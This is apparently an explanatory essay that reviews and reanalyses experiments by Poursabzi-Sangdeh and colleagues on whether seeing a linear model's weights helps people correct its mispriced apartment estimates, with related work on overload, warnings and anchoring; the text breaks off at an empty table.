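# Why seeing a model's weights and inputs can make people worse at correcting its errors

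## The apartment-price experiments

In 2021 five researchers at Microsoft published a test of the common assumption that people who can see how a statistical model works will be better at noticing when it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate what apartments in a single New York neighborhood had sold for, and showed most of them a model's prediction. Some participants could also see the numbers inside the model. When the model badly overpriced an apartment, these participants made worse estimates than people who saw only its predictions.

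The result comes from Experiment 1, which had 1,250 participants, and Experiment 2, which repeated the procedure with 750 other people and lower apartment prices.

### What each group saw

The model was a linear regression, about the simplest kind of statistical model there is. It multiplies each feature of an apartment (each input variable, such as the number of bathrooms) by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers fitted it to apartments on the Upper West Side that had sold between 2013 and 2015, using data from the property website StreetEasy, and rounded the weights to make them easy to read. The smaller version of the model used two features:

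predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The larger version used eight inputs, adding bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

Each participant was randomly assigned a version of the model, and it was also random whether that model was clear or black-box. A clear model showed its weights next to the features, while a black-box model showed only the features and the prediction. These two assignments produced four groups, each with about 250 people in Experiment 1. A fifth group of 252 people had no model and served as a baseline.

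The researchers made sure that the four groups with a model saw the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so that any difference between the groups' estimates had to come from how the screen presented the model. They fitted the two-feature model first, carried its two weights and its constant over to the eight-feature model unchanged, and then fitted the other six weights. They rounded every prediction they showed to the nearest $100,000 and picked only ordinary apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions agreed. The two models were also nearly identical in accuracy, explaining 82 percent of the variance in sale prices.

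Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment, so people with the two-feature model had information that the model did not use. Judgment researchers call this the broken-leg problem, after an anecdote about a model that predicts very well whether people will go to the movies in a given week. Anyone who knows that a particular person has a leg in a full-length cast should disregard the model's prediction for that person. Such situations are common in practice. One example in the paper's appendix is a mammography model that uses age, tumor density and a few facts about the tumor's shape, while the doctor has the whole image and the patient's records.

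### A session from start to finish

The participants were workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All had approval ratings above 97 percent, and each received a flat $2.50. They first read instructions, which for the clear groups included the model's arithmetic in plain English. They then had to answer a multiple-choice question about how many features the model used before they could continue.

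Participants trained on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the features and the model's prediction, gave their own estimate, and then learned the actual sale price, so they had a fair chance to learn how accurate the model was. The researchers chose the ten to cover a representative range of the model's errors, including some large ones. One three-bedroom apartment sold for $470,000 more than the two-feature model predicted. But training did not expose the weakness that mattered later, because the only apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms were two studios with one bathroom each.

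Twelve new apartments followed, this time without any feedback on sale prices. Each took three steps:

- Participants looked at the apartment, and at the weights if they had a clear model, and guessed what the model would predict. The researchers call this guess a simulation of the model.
- They saw the model's prediction and rated their confidence in it.
- They gave their own estimate of the sale price.

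People in the baseline group went straight to their own estimate. The first ten apartments were ordinary and came in random order. Apartments 11 and 12 had odd layouts, and the model's prices for them were far too high. The researchers always put these two last because earlier work had found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake, and a drop in trust partway through would have distorted the results for the ordinary apartments.

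The team registered its hypotheses before running the experiment. The researchers expected people with the clear two-feature model to simulate it best, and to follow it more closely on ordinary apartments than people with the black-box eight-feature model would follow theirs. For the odd apartments, they predicted that the groups would differ, but not in which direction. They reasoned that someone who understands a model may be better equipped to correct it, but may also follow it more readily because it makes sense to them. At the time, they suspected that the clear model would help.

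Most Americans have little feel for apartment prices on the Upper West Side and might lean on a model for that reason alone. For Experiment 2, the researchers therefore divided the sale prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them into line with median US prices, and recruited new participants. This time they registered a directional prediction that people with a clear model would correct large mistakes less well, and that the gap would be wider for the more unusual apartment.

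### Guessing the model and following it

The table gives the group averages. The first three measures cover the ten ordinary apartments. Simulation error is the distance between the model's prediction and a person's guess at that prediction. Deviation is the distance between the model's prediction and the person's final estimate of the price. Prediction error is the distance between that final estimate and the actual sale price.

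| | Clear, two features | Clear, eight features | Black box, two features | Black box, eight features | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: simulation error | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Experiment 1: deviation | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
| Experiment 1: prediction error | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |
| Experiment 1: estimate for apartment 12 | $1.48M | $1.38M | $1.36M | $1.25M | – |
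| Experiment 2: simulation error | $12,000 | $26,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | – |
| Experiment 2: deviation | $14,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 | – |
| Experiment 2: prediction error | $22,000 | $26,000 | $23,000 | $23,000 | $31,000 |
| Experiment 2: estimate for apartment 12 | $146,000 | $136,000 | $132,000 | $122,000 | – |

As expected, people with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions far better than the other three groups did, both in Experiment 1 (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001) and in Experiment 2 (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence that they do.

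Even so, an average miss of $132,000 is surprisingly large for this group, because the formula was on the screen. A participant who did the two multiplications would always have been within $50,000 of the displayed prediction, since the two numbers differed only by rounding. Many people evidently skipped the calculation and relied on a rough impression of the weights.

The clear eight-feature group was the worst of the four at simulating the model, worse even than people who saw no weights and had only the training examples to go on. Visible weights cut the average simulation error by $74,000 when there were two features and raised it by $22,000 when there were eight. The negative weight on total rooms may have been especially confusing. It accounted for the overlap between total rooms and the counts of bedrooms and bathrooms, but a participant could easily have taken it for a mistake.

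People who were better able to simulate the model did not follow it more closely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had preregistered a comparison between the clear two-feature group and the black-box eight-feature group. On the ordinary apartments, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates deviated from the model's (p = 0.5 in Experiment 1 and p = 0.63 in Experiment 2).

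An analysis of Experiment 1 in the paper's appendix separates the effect of visible weights from the effect of the number of features. On ordinary apartments, people who could see the weights strayed somewhat farther from the model's predictions, by about $12,000 on average (F(1, 994) = 5.83, p = 0.016). The difference in Experiment 2 was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.07). Although the difference is small and the researchers had not preregistered the comparison, the result counts against the idea that seeing the weights generally makes people follow a model more closely.

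People would have done better to follow the model on these ten apartments. Based on the published table of apartments, the model's average error before rounding was about $180,000, while people who had the model missed by $232,000 to $248,000. "Ordinary" refers to the apartments' layout, though, and the model's predictions for them could still be far off. Apartment 3, with three bedrooms and two bathrooms, sold for $2.53 million, and the two-feature model priced it $560,000 too low. That error is larger in dollars than the one on apartment 11, but smaller as a share of the sale price (22 percent against 83 percent), and no one could have anticipated it from the number of bedrooms or bathrooms.

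### Apartment 12

Apartment 12 has one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. In the two-feature formula, the bathrooms add $1,050,000, the floor area adds $726,000 and the constant subtracts $260,000, so the predicted price is $1,516,000. With one bathroom it would be $816,000, so the model adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a home where one person or a couple would live. The eight-feature model predicts $1,475,960. Both predictions round to $1.5 million, which is the figure everyone with a model saw.

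Participants with the clear model could see that the apartment had three bathrooms and that the model added $350,000 for each, which was all they needed to see what had gone wrong. Participants with the black-box model couldn't see the price attached to the bathrooms. Yet in Experiment 1, people with the clear two-feature model estimated the price at $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's own figure, while people with the black-box version estimated $1.36 million. With eight features, the averages were $1.38 million for the clear model and $1.25 million for the black-box model. The clear groups deviated significantly less from the model's prediction than the black-box groups (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003).

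Experiment 2 scaled all prices down to a tenth. With two features, the averages were $146,000 for the clear model and $132,000 for the black box. With eight features, they were $136,000 and $122,000. The statistical evidence was stronger than in the first experiment (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001), even though the sample was smaller. It also counts for more because the researchers had committed in advance to the direction of the difference.

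In Experiment 1, the average estimates differ by $120,000 to $130,000, roughly 8 percent of the model's prediction. The tests, however, use deviation from the prediction, which ignores direction. For apartment 12, answers of $1.7 million and $1.3 million both deviate by $200,000, although the first makes the model's mistake worse and the second partly corrects it. Calculated from the published variance tables, the average deviation of the clear groups was only about $37,000 smaller than that of the black-box groups in Experiment 1, and about $7,000 smaller in Experiment 2. These are modest effects, around a fifth and a third of a standard deviation respectively.

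The $37,000 gap in deviation and the gap of about $125,000 in average estimates are consistent only if a fair number of people guessed above $1.5 million and the overshooting was worse in the clear groups. The average of $1.48 million must therefore come partly from people who went above the model's figure and offset others who had marked it down, not just from people copying the model. Perhaps some of them looked at the weights, decided that bathrooms were valuable, and added a little more, but this is a guess because the experiments did not record how anyone reasoned.

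The number of features also seems to have affected people's average estimates. People with an eight-feature model priced apartment 12 about $100,000 lower than people with the two-feature model, though both groups had seen the same prediction. When measured as deviation, the difference was not significant in Experiment 1 (p = 0.29) and was borderline in Experiment 2 (p = 0.045). The researchers concluded that the number of features had no strong effect on error correction (giving a better estimate than the model when the model is badly wrong), and used only the two-feature model when they returned to the question in Experiment 4.

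We can't know exactly how wrong the estimates were, because apartment 12 is not real. The researchers looked for a real apartment with a strange layout on which both models made the same large mistake, but found none in their data and made one up. They were confident that the model overpriced it, and the most similar real apartment supports them. Apartment 11 is slightly larger, has one fewer bathroom, and sold for $649,000. If that price is any guide, even the most skeptical group's estimate of $1.25 million was several hundred thousand dollars too high. All four groups with a model gave higher estimates than the group without one. The researchers suspect anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates toward it.

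### Apartment 11

Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet. The two-feature model prices it at $1,190,000 and the eight-feature model at $1,099,550. Both prices are far too high, but they differ, even as rounded on the screen, so comparing two features with eight isn't fair. The comparison of clear with black-box models is still fair, because each clear group has a black-box counterpart that saw the same prediction.

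The two main measures appear to contradict each other for this apartment. Deviation from the model's prediction did not differ significantly among the four groups in Experiment 1 (p = 0.38) or between clear and black-box models in Experiment 2 (p = 0.069). By that measure, people with clear models corrected the mistake about as well as everyone else. But their prediction error, the distance from the actual price, was significantly larger in both Experiment 1 (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001) and Experiment 2 (F(1, 594) = 7.16, p = 0.008).

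Some arithmetic with the two-feature model helps. The sale price and the prediction are $541,000 apart. Suppose that every estimate fell somewhere between them. Each dollar of distance from the prediction would then be a dollar gained toward the sale price:

- An estimate of $900,000 has a deviation of $290,000 and an error of $251,000.
- An estimate of $1,000,000 has a deviation of $190,000 and an error of $351,000.

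For any estimate between the actual price and the model's prediction, the two distances add up to $541,000. If every estimate fell in that range, tests on deviation and on error would have to give the same result, because each person's error would be $541,000 minus their deviation. The tests gave different results, so a good many estimates must have fallen outside the range. Someone who answers $1,380,000 has the same $190,000 deviation as someone who answers $1,000,000, but their error is $731,000. If more people in the clear groups overshot the model, or overshot it by more, the average error in those groups would rise while the average deviation hardly changed.

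Estimates below the sale price can also weaken the connection, since they are far from the prediction and may be far from the truth too. We can't tell from the tests alone which of these happened. Overshooting is the more likely explanation, because the numbers for apartment 12 also require that the clear groups went further past the model's prediction. Readers can check this against the histograms in the paper's appendix, which plot every group's estimates alongside the sale price and the model's prediction.

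Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest that the deviation result was weak because two bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment may not be unusual enough. They may well be right, but that would not explain the difference in prediction error. Prediction error is the more important outcome because someone buying an apartment cares how far an estimate is from the real price, not from the model's prediction. The researchers seem to have recognized the weakness of their measure, because in Experiment 4 they switched to a signed difference that shows whether a person has moved away from the model in the right direction.

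On apartment 11, people without a model made smaller errors than the four groups that had one, both in Experiment 1 (t(1245) = −7.99, p < 0.001) and in Experiment 2 (t(745) = −6.41, p < 0.001). But on the ordinary apartments in Experiment 1, people working alone were off by $331,000 on average, nearly $100,000 more than people with a model, and the model by itself was more accurate than either. People who have a model end up somewhere between its prediction and what they would have said without it. This helps when the model is more accurate than they are, but it hurts when the model makes a large error, such as adding $350,000 for a second bathroom in a small apartment.

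Compared with the effect of having a model at all, the choice between a clear and a black-box display made little difference to accuracy on ordinary apartments. In Experiment 1, the largest gap in prediction error between any two groups with a model was about $16,000, or 1 percent of the average sale price. In Experiment 2, it was $4,000, or about 3 percent. The clear eight-feature group had the largest errors in both experiments.

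### Limits of the design

In these two experiments, the evidence that visible weights do harm comes from two apartments, both of which the model overprices because it gives too much weight to bathrooms. We can use the statistical tests to judge how confident to be that other people would respond to apartment 12 in the same way, but not to predict how people would respond to a different kind of mistake, such as pricing an apartment far too low because the model's inputs don't include the view. Experiment 4 later added a third odd apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the same gap appeared among people who received no warning about the layout. This result strengthens the evidence, but only for errors caused by the bathroom weight.

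Both odd apartments also came last, after ten for which relying on the model had been sensible. The order was the same for every group, so it cannot explain the difference between them. But the experiments describe people who had already seen twenty apartments and had received no feedback since training. Someone who had just seen the model fail badly might examine the weights more critically.

The participants were lay people who were paid the same however accurate their estimates were, so they had little reason to spend time on the weights. The size of the simulation errors suggests that many didn't. An experienced real-estate agent with money at stake might well use the same display differently. The researchers, as experts, found the model's weak spot by looking at its weights. They noticed how much additional bathrooms raised its price estimates, and built apartment 12 to exploit this.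 They point out that this analysis would have been harder with a black-box model. So visible weights can help someone who is looking for a model's errors, even if they did not help people who were pricing one apartment after another.

The results from a linear regression may also not apply to more complex models. Participants with a black-box model had no reason to think that it was simple, so the researchers argue that these groups show how people deal with hidden models of any complexity, including deep neural networks. This seems fair for the black-box groups. It is harder to say what the clear condition would look like for a neural network, which has no short list of weights to display. The researchers deliberately left out such models because they often outperform simpler ones, so any difference between groups might have come from the quality of the predictions or the number of features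 rather than from the display.

Details of the two models could also have mattered. People may have found bathrooms and square footage an odd pair to base a price on, and bedrooms and bathrooms more natural. Those with the two-feature model could see six other facts that it left out, and nobody told them that including these would not have made it more accurate. Both points could affect how closely people followed the model in general, but neither explains very well why people who could see the weights did worse on apartment 12 in particular, whether the model used two features or eight.

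In Experiment 3, people priced every apartment on their own before they saw the model, and the clear groups' disadvantage did not appear. Any effect of visible weights on error correction therefore depends on the conditions, even with the same apartments and the same model.

### Preprint, published paper and data

The paper's claim about mistakes changed in strength between versions. One 2018 abstract reported only that clear models "did not improve" people's ability to correct a model's mistakes. In another version of the preprint, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) wrote that greater transparency "hampered" people's ability to detect a sizable mistake. The 2021 abstract keeps the claim of harm and adds a likely cause, information overload.

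"Did not improve" would be true even if the display made no difference, and it fairly describes the deviation results for apartment 11. It is too weak for the prediction errors on apartment 11 and for the results on apartment 12, where the clear groups did worse in two separate samples. The stronger wording is better supported if it refers only to this kind of mistake and this way of working with a model. Neither Experiment 1 nor Experiment 2 was designed to identify the cause.

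The researchers also changed how they describe deviation from the model's prediction. In the preprint, they treated a small deviation as a sign of high trust. In the published version, they describe the same measure as how closely people follow the model. This is more accurate, because people may give a price near the prediction without trusting it if they already had that price in mind.

Experiment 2 closely repeated Experiment 1. Experiment 4 used apartment 12 again at the original prices, without the simulation step, and the gap reappeared when there was no warning. The result therefore held in three samples of different people. But one team ran all three experiments, recruiting on one platform and using the same invented apartment, so they are better evidence that the effect is stable than that it extends to other settings. Foroughp's public repository *Manipulating and Measuring Model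 Interpretability*, on the code-sharing site GitHub, contains the data and code needed to reproduce every figure and statistical test in the published paper. The data include individual estimates, so anyone can count how many people in each group priced apartments 11 and 12 above the model's prediction.

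## Information overload and overlooked inputs

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected visible weights to help people catch the model's mistakes, but the first two experiments contradicted this expectation. They favor information overload as the explanation, meaning that a display holds so much detail that people overlook part of it. They designed Experiment 4, with 800 new participants, to test this idea.

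### The proposed explanation

People with a clear model have more numbers to look at than people with a black-box model. According to the researchers, they give some of their attention to the weights instead of the apartment. They don't notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms, so they see no reason to doubt the model's price and give an estimate close to it. People with a black-box model have little to look at besides the apartment, so they are more likely to notice the layout and estimate a lower price than the model's.

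This would also explain why the clear groups did no worse in Experiment 3. Participants had already looked at each layout without the weights on the screen, so the weights were less likely to distract them later.

The overload here is visual, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues distinguish in a footnote from load on working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine facts while they think. A person with plenty of memory to spare can still fail to look at the number of bedrooms, or can read every number and then lose track halfway through a multiplication. Load on working memory seems less relevant to apartment 12, because the model had already done the arithmetic by the time people gave their own estimates, and they only had to notice that something was odd.

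The researchers did not measure attention, and they acknowledge that their test of overload assumes the weights interfere with how people take in information. An eye tracker could have shown whether people with a clear model spent less time looking at the bedrooms and bathrooms. Asking people afterwards, without warning, how many bathrooms the last apartment had would have been a cheaper check.

### Experiment 4

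The experiment used only the two-feature model. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a clear or black-box version, and to see or not see an outlier message. This message warned that an apartment had an unusual layout. There were four groups of about 200 people, and each participant received a flat $1.00.

Participants trained on five apartments and then priced eight more. The first five of the eight had ordinary layouts. The sixth and eighth were invented apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms, shown in random order, and the seventh was an ordinary one-bedroom apartment. One invented apartment was apartment 12 from the earlier experiments, with 726 square feet, and the other had only 350 square feet. For the smaller one, the two-feature formula still added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and predicted $1,140,000, which appeared on the screen as $1.1 million.

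For each apartment, people saw the model's prediction, rated their confidence in it and gave their own estimate. They did not guess the prediction first, because the researchers wanted to rule out anchoring on that guess.

In the groups with a message, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used red text above the two odd apartments to point out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A second line read, "Please take the unusual configuration of this apartment into consideration when making predictions."

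The average estimates were as follows.

| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Price shown by the model | $1.5M | $1.1M |
| Clear model, no message | $1.43M | $1.03M |
| Black-box model, no message | $1.32M | $0.92M |
| Clear model, with message | $1.27M | $0.89M |
| Black-box model, with message | $1.27M | $0.84M |

Without a message, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the inflated price, both for the larger apartment (t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001) and for the smaller one (t(395) = −3.51, p < 0.001). The gap was about $110,000 for each apartment. Nobody had guessed the model's prediction beforehand, so the harm from visible weights does not depend on making that guess.

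The message lowered estimates for both apartments (t(791) = −4.72 and t(795) = −5.00, both p < 0.001). Among people who saw it, the clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.996 for the larger apartment and p = 0.101 for the smaller). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the message helped people notice something they would otherwise have missed because of information overload.

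### Did the message remove the gap?

The researchers found a significant gap without the message and a non-significant one with it, but they tested each gap separately. Showing that the message changed the gap requires an interaction test, which compares the two gaps directly, and they report none for this experiment.

The published figures allow a rough test of the change in the gap. For the larger apartment, the message lowered estimates by about $105,000 on average. Dividing this by the t-value of 4.72 gives a standard error (the typical amount by which chance would shift such a figure) of about $22,000. A difference between two gaps has twice the standard error of an average effect across the same four groups, or about $44,000 here. The gap shrank by $110,000, which is two and a half standard errors and corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01.

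For the smaller apartment, the standard error is about the same, but the gap shrank only from $110,000 to $50,000. That drop is less than one and a half standard errors (p ≈ 0.17), so it could easily be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from roughly −$10,000 to $110,000, which is as large as the gap without any message. These calculations use rounded averages, but the rounding doesn't change the conclusion for either apartment. The message probably closed the gap for the 726-square-foot apartment, but it is unclear whether it did so for the smaller one.

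The wording of the message could also close the gap even if nobody had overlooked anything. The first line draws attention to the layout, as a test of overload should, but the second asks people to use the layout in their estimates. A cooperative participant could take this as a request to change the price. Someone who had noticed the three bathrooms all along, but accepted the model's price because $350,000 per bathroom looked authoritative, might then lower their estimate too.

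The message lowered the average in the black-box groups, who saw no weights, by $50,000 for the larger apartment and $80,000 for the smaller one. In the clear groups, it lowered the average by $160,000 and $140,000. Part of the message's effect therefore doesn't depend on visible weights. Some people with a black-box model may also have missed the layout, and the message would have helped them for the same reason. Testing a version with only the first line would help separate the effect of noticing the layout from the effect of being asked to adjust.

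Information overload could explain only part of the overall error, because people who noticed the layout still priced the apartments too high. If apartment 12 is worth about as much as apartment 11, which sold for $649,000, the model overprices it by roughly $850,000. People with the clear model took $70,000 off the displayed price, people with the black-box model took off $180,000, and people who had read an explicit warning took off $230,000. The pattern was similar for the smaller apartment. During training, participants had seen two apartments of about 550 square feet sell for $455,000 and $824,000, yet even those who got the warning valued 350 square feet at $840,000 or more.

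### Two weights and eight

In Experiments 1 and 2, people's estimates for apartment 12 were closest to the model's inflated price when the clear model showed two weights, not eight. If detail on the screen made people worse at correcting the model, showing eight weights should have done more harm than showing two.

That comparison is slightly biased against the overload account, because people with a black-box model also gave lower estimates when the model used eight features. They may have been responding to the number of features. A better test is to compare estimates with and without visible weights at each model size. By that measure, the six additional weights made almost no difference. In Experiment 1, visible weights raised the average estimate by $120,000 with two features and by $130,000 with eight. In Experiment 2, where prices were a tenth as high, they raised it by $14,000 in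 both cases.

The researchers' tests do not settle this question because they measure how far participants' predictions were from the model's, regardless of direction. On that measure, the interaction between visible weights and the number of features was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.069 and p = 0.129).

The overload account could still be right if two weights are already enough to distract people and the other six add no further distraction. But the clear two-feature display adds only two weights and a constant to what the black-box display shows, and "overload" seems a strong word for three numbers.

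The weights might instead draw people's attention to the features the model uses. Three bathrooms are strange only with one bedroom, and the two-feature model does not use bedrooms. A person following its formula would look at the bathrooms and floor area, which have weights beside them, and might never look at the bedroom count, even on a fairly sparse display. If so, showing the weights should have done less harm with the eight-feature model, which also gives bedrooms a weight. But visible weights raised estimates by about the same amount for both models, which counts against this explanation as well.

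Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found better support for overload when they looked again at the ordinary apartments in the first two experiments. The clear eight-feature group, which saw the most numbers on screen, did worse than the other three groups on simulation error (p < 0.001 in both experiments), deviation (p = 0.018 and p = 0.012) and prediction error (p = 0.007 and p < 0.001).

The researchers singled out this group after looking at the plots, so these p-values are too low. Because any of the four groups could have stood out, a cautious reader might multiply the p-values by four, which would raise the two for deviation to about 0.07 and 0.05. But the same group did worst in two separate samples, which is hard to explain by chance.

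On ordinary apartments, however, people who saw eight weights moved too far from a model they should have followed, whereas on apartment 12, people who saw the weights stayed too close to a model they should have corrected. Overlooking an odd input explains why someone would stay close to the model, but not why someone would move away from it. Confusion might explain moving away, for instance confusion over the negative weight on total rooms. Too much detail could cause both inattention and confusion, but if "overload" covers both errors, it no longer predicts which will occur.

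### When complexity costs time instead of accuracy

Research on working memory suggests that complicated explanations don't necessarily make people less accurate, as long as they take the time to work through them. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments in which a fictional system recommended recipes or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the system's explanation, a set of if-then rules, to work out a recommendation, to check one the system had made, or to decide whether changing the inputs would change the answer.

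Lage and colleagues varied the number and length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and how many new concepts the rules introduced, meaning combinations of conditions that people have to treat as a unit. When the rules named a concept, readers had to find its definition and remember it while they read on. Each additional concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, compared with about one second for an additional line. People were also faster when the rules spelled a combination out in full than when they referred to it by name, which the researchers had not expected.

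None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer on harder explanations. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people they recruited.

Participants in the apartment experiments received a flat fee, so they earned more per hour by finishing sooner and had less reason to slow down. A complicated display may lead to mistakes mainly when people won't spend extra time on it. If so, a bonus for accurate estimates should make the clear groups take longer and shrink their disadvantage on apartment 12.

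The comparison is also limited because Lage and colleagues' task tested whether people could apply rules that were right by definition. No participant had to decide whether a rule gave a bad answer for an unusual case. Someone can apply a formula correctly and still not notice that its result is absurd, as the clear two-feature groups may have done with apartment 12.

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) uses a stricter definition of harm from complexity, under which an explanation is harmful if people who study it then answer less accurately than people who learn on their own. One of the paper's hypotheses is that this happens when a machine-learned theory is too complex for people to recall in full. The choice of comparison group also matters in the apartment experiments. Compared with people who had no model, even those shown the clear eight-feature display did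 better on ordinary apartments, but people shown any of the four displays did worse on apartment 11.

Designers can also try to limit the load directly. In 2020, Abdul and colleagues presented COGAM, a method for explanations that chart each feature's effect as a curve. According to *Incremental XAI* (2024), COGAM balances accuracy against the number of visual pieces a reader has to take in, replacing some curves with simple linear effects and smoothing others. The usual alternative is to show fewer features, which limits how much an explanation can express. Both approaches make a model easier to read, but the apartment study suggests that this is not enough to make people catch its errors. The clear two-feature model was the easiest of the four to simulate, yet people corrected its inflated price the least.

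### Automatic outlier warnings

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a second model could detect unusual cases and warn people about them. In Experiment 4, a warning improved estimates whether or not people could see the weights, which gives some reason for optimism. But the researchers wrote the warning themselves, for two apartments they had invented to expose a flaw they already knew about. It never appeared on an apartment that the model had priced well.

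An automatic detector would make mistakes. Suppose it flagged every apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. It would flag both odd apartments, but also every studio, since a studio has one bathroom and no separate bedroom. One of the ordinary test apartments in Experiment 4 was a studio that sold for $775,000. The model priced it at $630,000, which was already too low. If people had responded to a warning by lowering their estimates, as they did for the odd apartments, they would have moved farther from the real price.

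A better detector could learn from past sales that studios with one bathroom are common, but it would still judge only whether the inputs are unusual, not whether the prediction is wrong. In the first experiments, the model priced apartment 3 far too low even though its layout was normal, so a warning about unusual layouts would not have helped.

Warnings might also affect the cases that don't get one. People who have learned to expect red text when something is wrong could take its absence as a sign that the model's price is sound. The ordinary apartment between the two odd ones would be a good test of this. It sold for $1.17 million, the model priced it at $878,000, and no group saw a message about it. If people who had just seen a warning followed the model more closely on that apartment than people who had not, the warning would have a drawback that doesn't show up in the researchers'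 published comparisons, which cover only the two odd apartments.

### Weights on request

The researchers' other suggestion is to hide a model's weights until the user asks for them. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied a similar arrangement with a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. Like the apartment model, the program was a linear regression. It used the 600 words that best predicted people's moods, and added up the weights of those that appeared in a text. One version showed only the overall rating, on a meter. The other also colored each word by its effect on the rating.

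In the first study, 74 people wrote about an emotional experience with each version. Before trying them, they expected the version with colored words to be somewhat more accurate. Afterwards, half preferred it and half preferred the plain meter. Thirteen people said the coloring distracted them, which may be a sign of visual overload, but a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions (p = 0.95). People answered the questionnaire after they had finished writing, and Springer and Whittaker note that measuring load during the task might have given a different result.

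Hiding a model's workings can make it look more capable than it is. Of the people who explained why they preferred the plain meter, about a quarter believed that it considered the text as a whole, when both versions only added up individual words. Several people who saw the coloring spotted mistakes. One had written "isolated" as the most negative thought in the text, but the program had marked the word as unimportant. The program was often wrong, with an average error of about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

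The second study consisted of interviews with twelve students. Half saw the colored words as they typed. The other half saw only the meter until they finished writing, then pressed a button labeled "How was this rating calculated?" Some students wanted to see only a few important words. Some were puzzled that the program treated "I" as slightly negative, although research links frequent use of it to low mood. Others expected the rating to reflect the ratio of positive to negative words and found that it didn't. One of them looked again and realized that a single strong word such as "upset" could outweigh several mild ones. Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with a simple display and letting people ask for more detail.

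Their participants were reacting to a program that rated their own feelings, so they could check its output against what they already knew. A person pricing apartments in an unfamiliar neighborhood knows much less, and may not recognize a weight of $350,000 per bathroom as a mistake. The interviews also can't show how often people would ask for the details in everyday use, because pressing the button was part of the session.

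For apartment 12, there is reason to expect that showing the weights only on request would do no worse than a black-box model. People who never asked for the weights would be in the same position as the black-box groups, who corrected the price more than the clear groups did. People who did ask might do so because the three bathrooms had already made them suspicious, and they could then see from the weights where the extra $700,000 came from. People who open the weights out of habit on every apartment would be at risk, because they would see the same screen as the clear groups. An experiment on this would need to record who asked for the weights and whether they asked before or after they doubted the price.

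## Anchoring on the first number seen

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered anchoring as a second explanation for the clear groups' mistakes, after information overload. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. People start from the number in front of them and usually adjust too little.

In the apartment experiments, three numbers could have worked this way:

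- the model's prediction, which everyone with a model saw before giving a final estimate
- the participant's own guess at that prediction, in Experiments 1 and 2
- the participant's own earlier estimate of the sale price, in Experiment 3

The model's prediction may explain why people with a model priced apartment 12 higher than people without one. But every group with a model saw the same $1.5 million prediction, so it cannot by itself explain why the clear groups stayed closer to it than the black-box groups did. The participants' earlier guesses might explain that difference, because they could vary between groups and were still on the screen when people gave their final estimates.

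### Why an easy model could give a higher anchor

Someone who works through the clear two-feature formula for apartment 12 gets $1,516,000 and guesses that the model will predict about $1.5 million. People with a black-box model had no formula to work through and, according to the researchers, made lower guesses, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the strange layout.

Suppose the model predicts $1.5 million, a person with the clear model guesses the same amount, and a person with the black-box model guesses $1.1 million. If each settles halfway between their own guess and the model's prediction, the person with the clear model answers $1.5 million and the person with the black-box model answers $1.3 million. Their answers differ even if both noticed the three bathrooms and trust the model equally. Being good at simulating the model is a disadvantage here, because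 the person's own guess then repeats the model's error.

A wrong guess could also help for a reason unrelated to anchoring. People whose guess was $400,000 too low have just been surprised and may look at the apartment again to find out why, while people who guessed correctly have no surprise to explain.

Both versions fit the two-feature groups better than the eight-feature groups. People with the clear eight-feature model were the worst at simulating it on ordinary apartments, yet visible weights raised their average estimate for apartment 12 by about as much as in the two-feature groups. They may still have guessed high for that apartment, because they could also see that the model added $350,000 per bathroom. Their individual guesses for apartment 12 would show whether they did.

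### Experiment 3

The researchers designed Experiment 3 to measure weight of advice, the share of the gap between a person's first estimate and the model's prediction that the person closes in the final estimate. Participants therefore had to make an estimate before seeing the model. The researchers recruited 1,000 new participants for a flat $1.50 each and excluded the responses of one who reported technical problems. About 200 people used each of the four versions of the model from Experiment 1, and a fifth group saw predictions labeled as a human expert's.

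Participants trained on three apartments without a model, and the instructions didn't mention one. They then priced all twelve test apartments in random order. After that, the researchers introduced the model and took participants through the same twelve apartments again, with apartments 11 and 12 last. For each apartment, participants saw a reminder of their first estimate, then the model's prediction, and then gave a final estimate.

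| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
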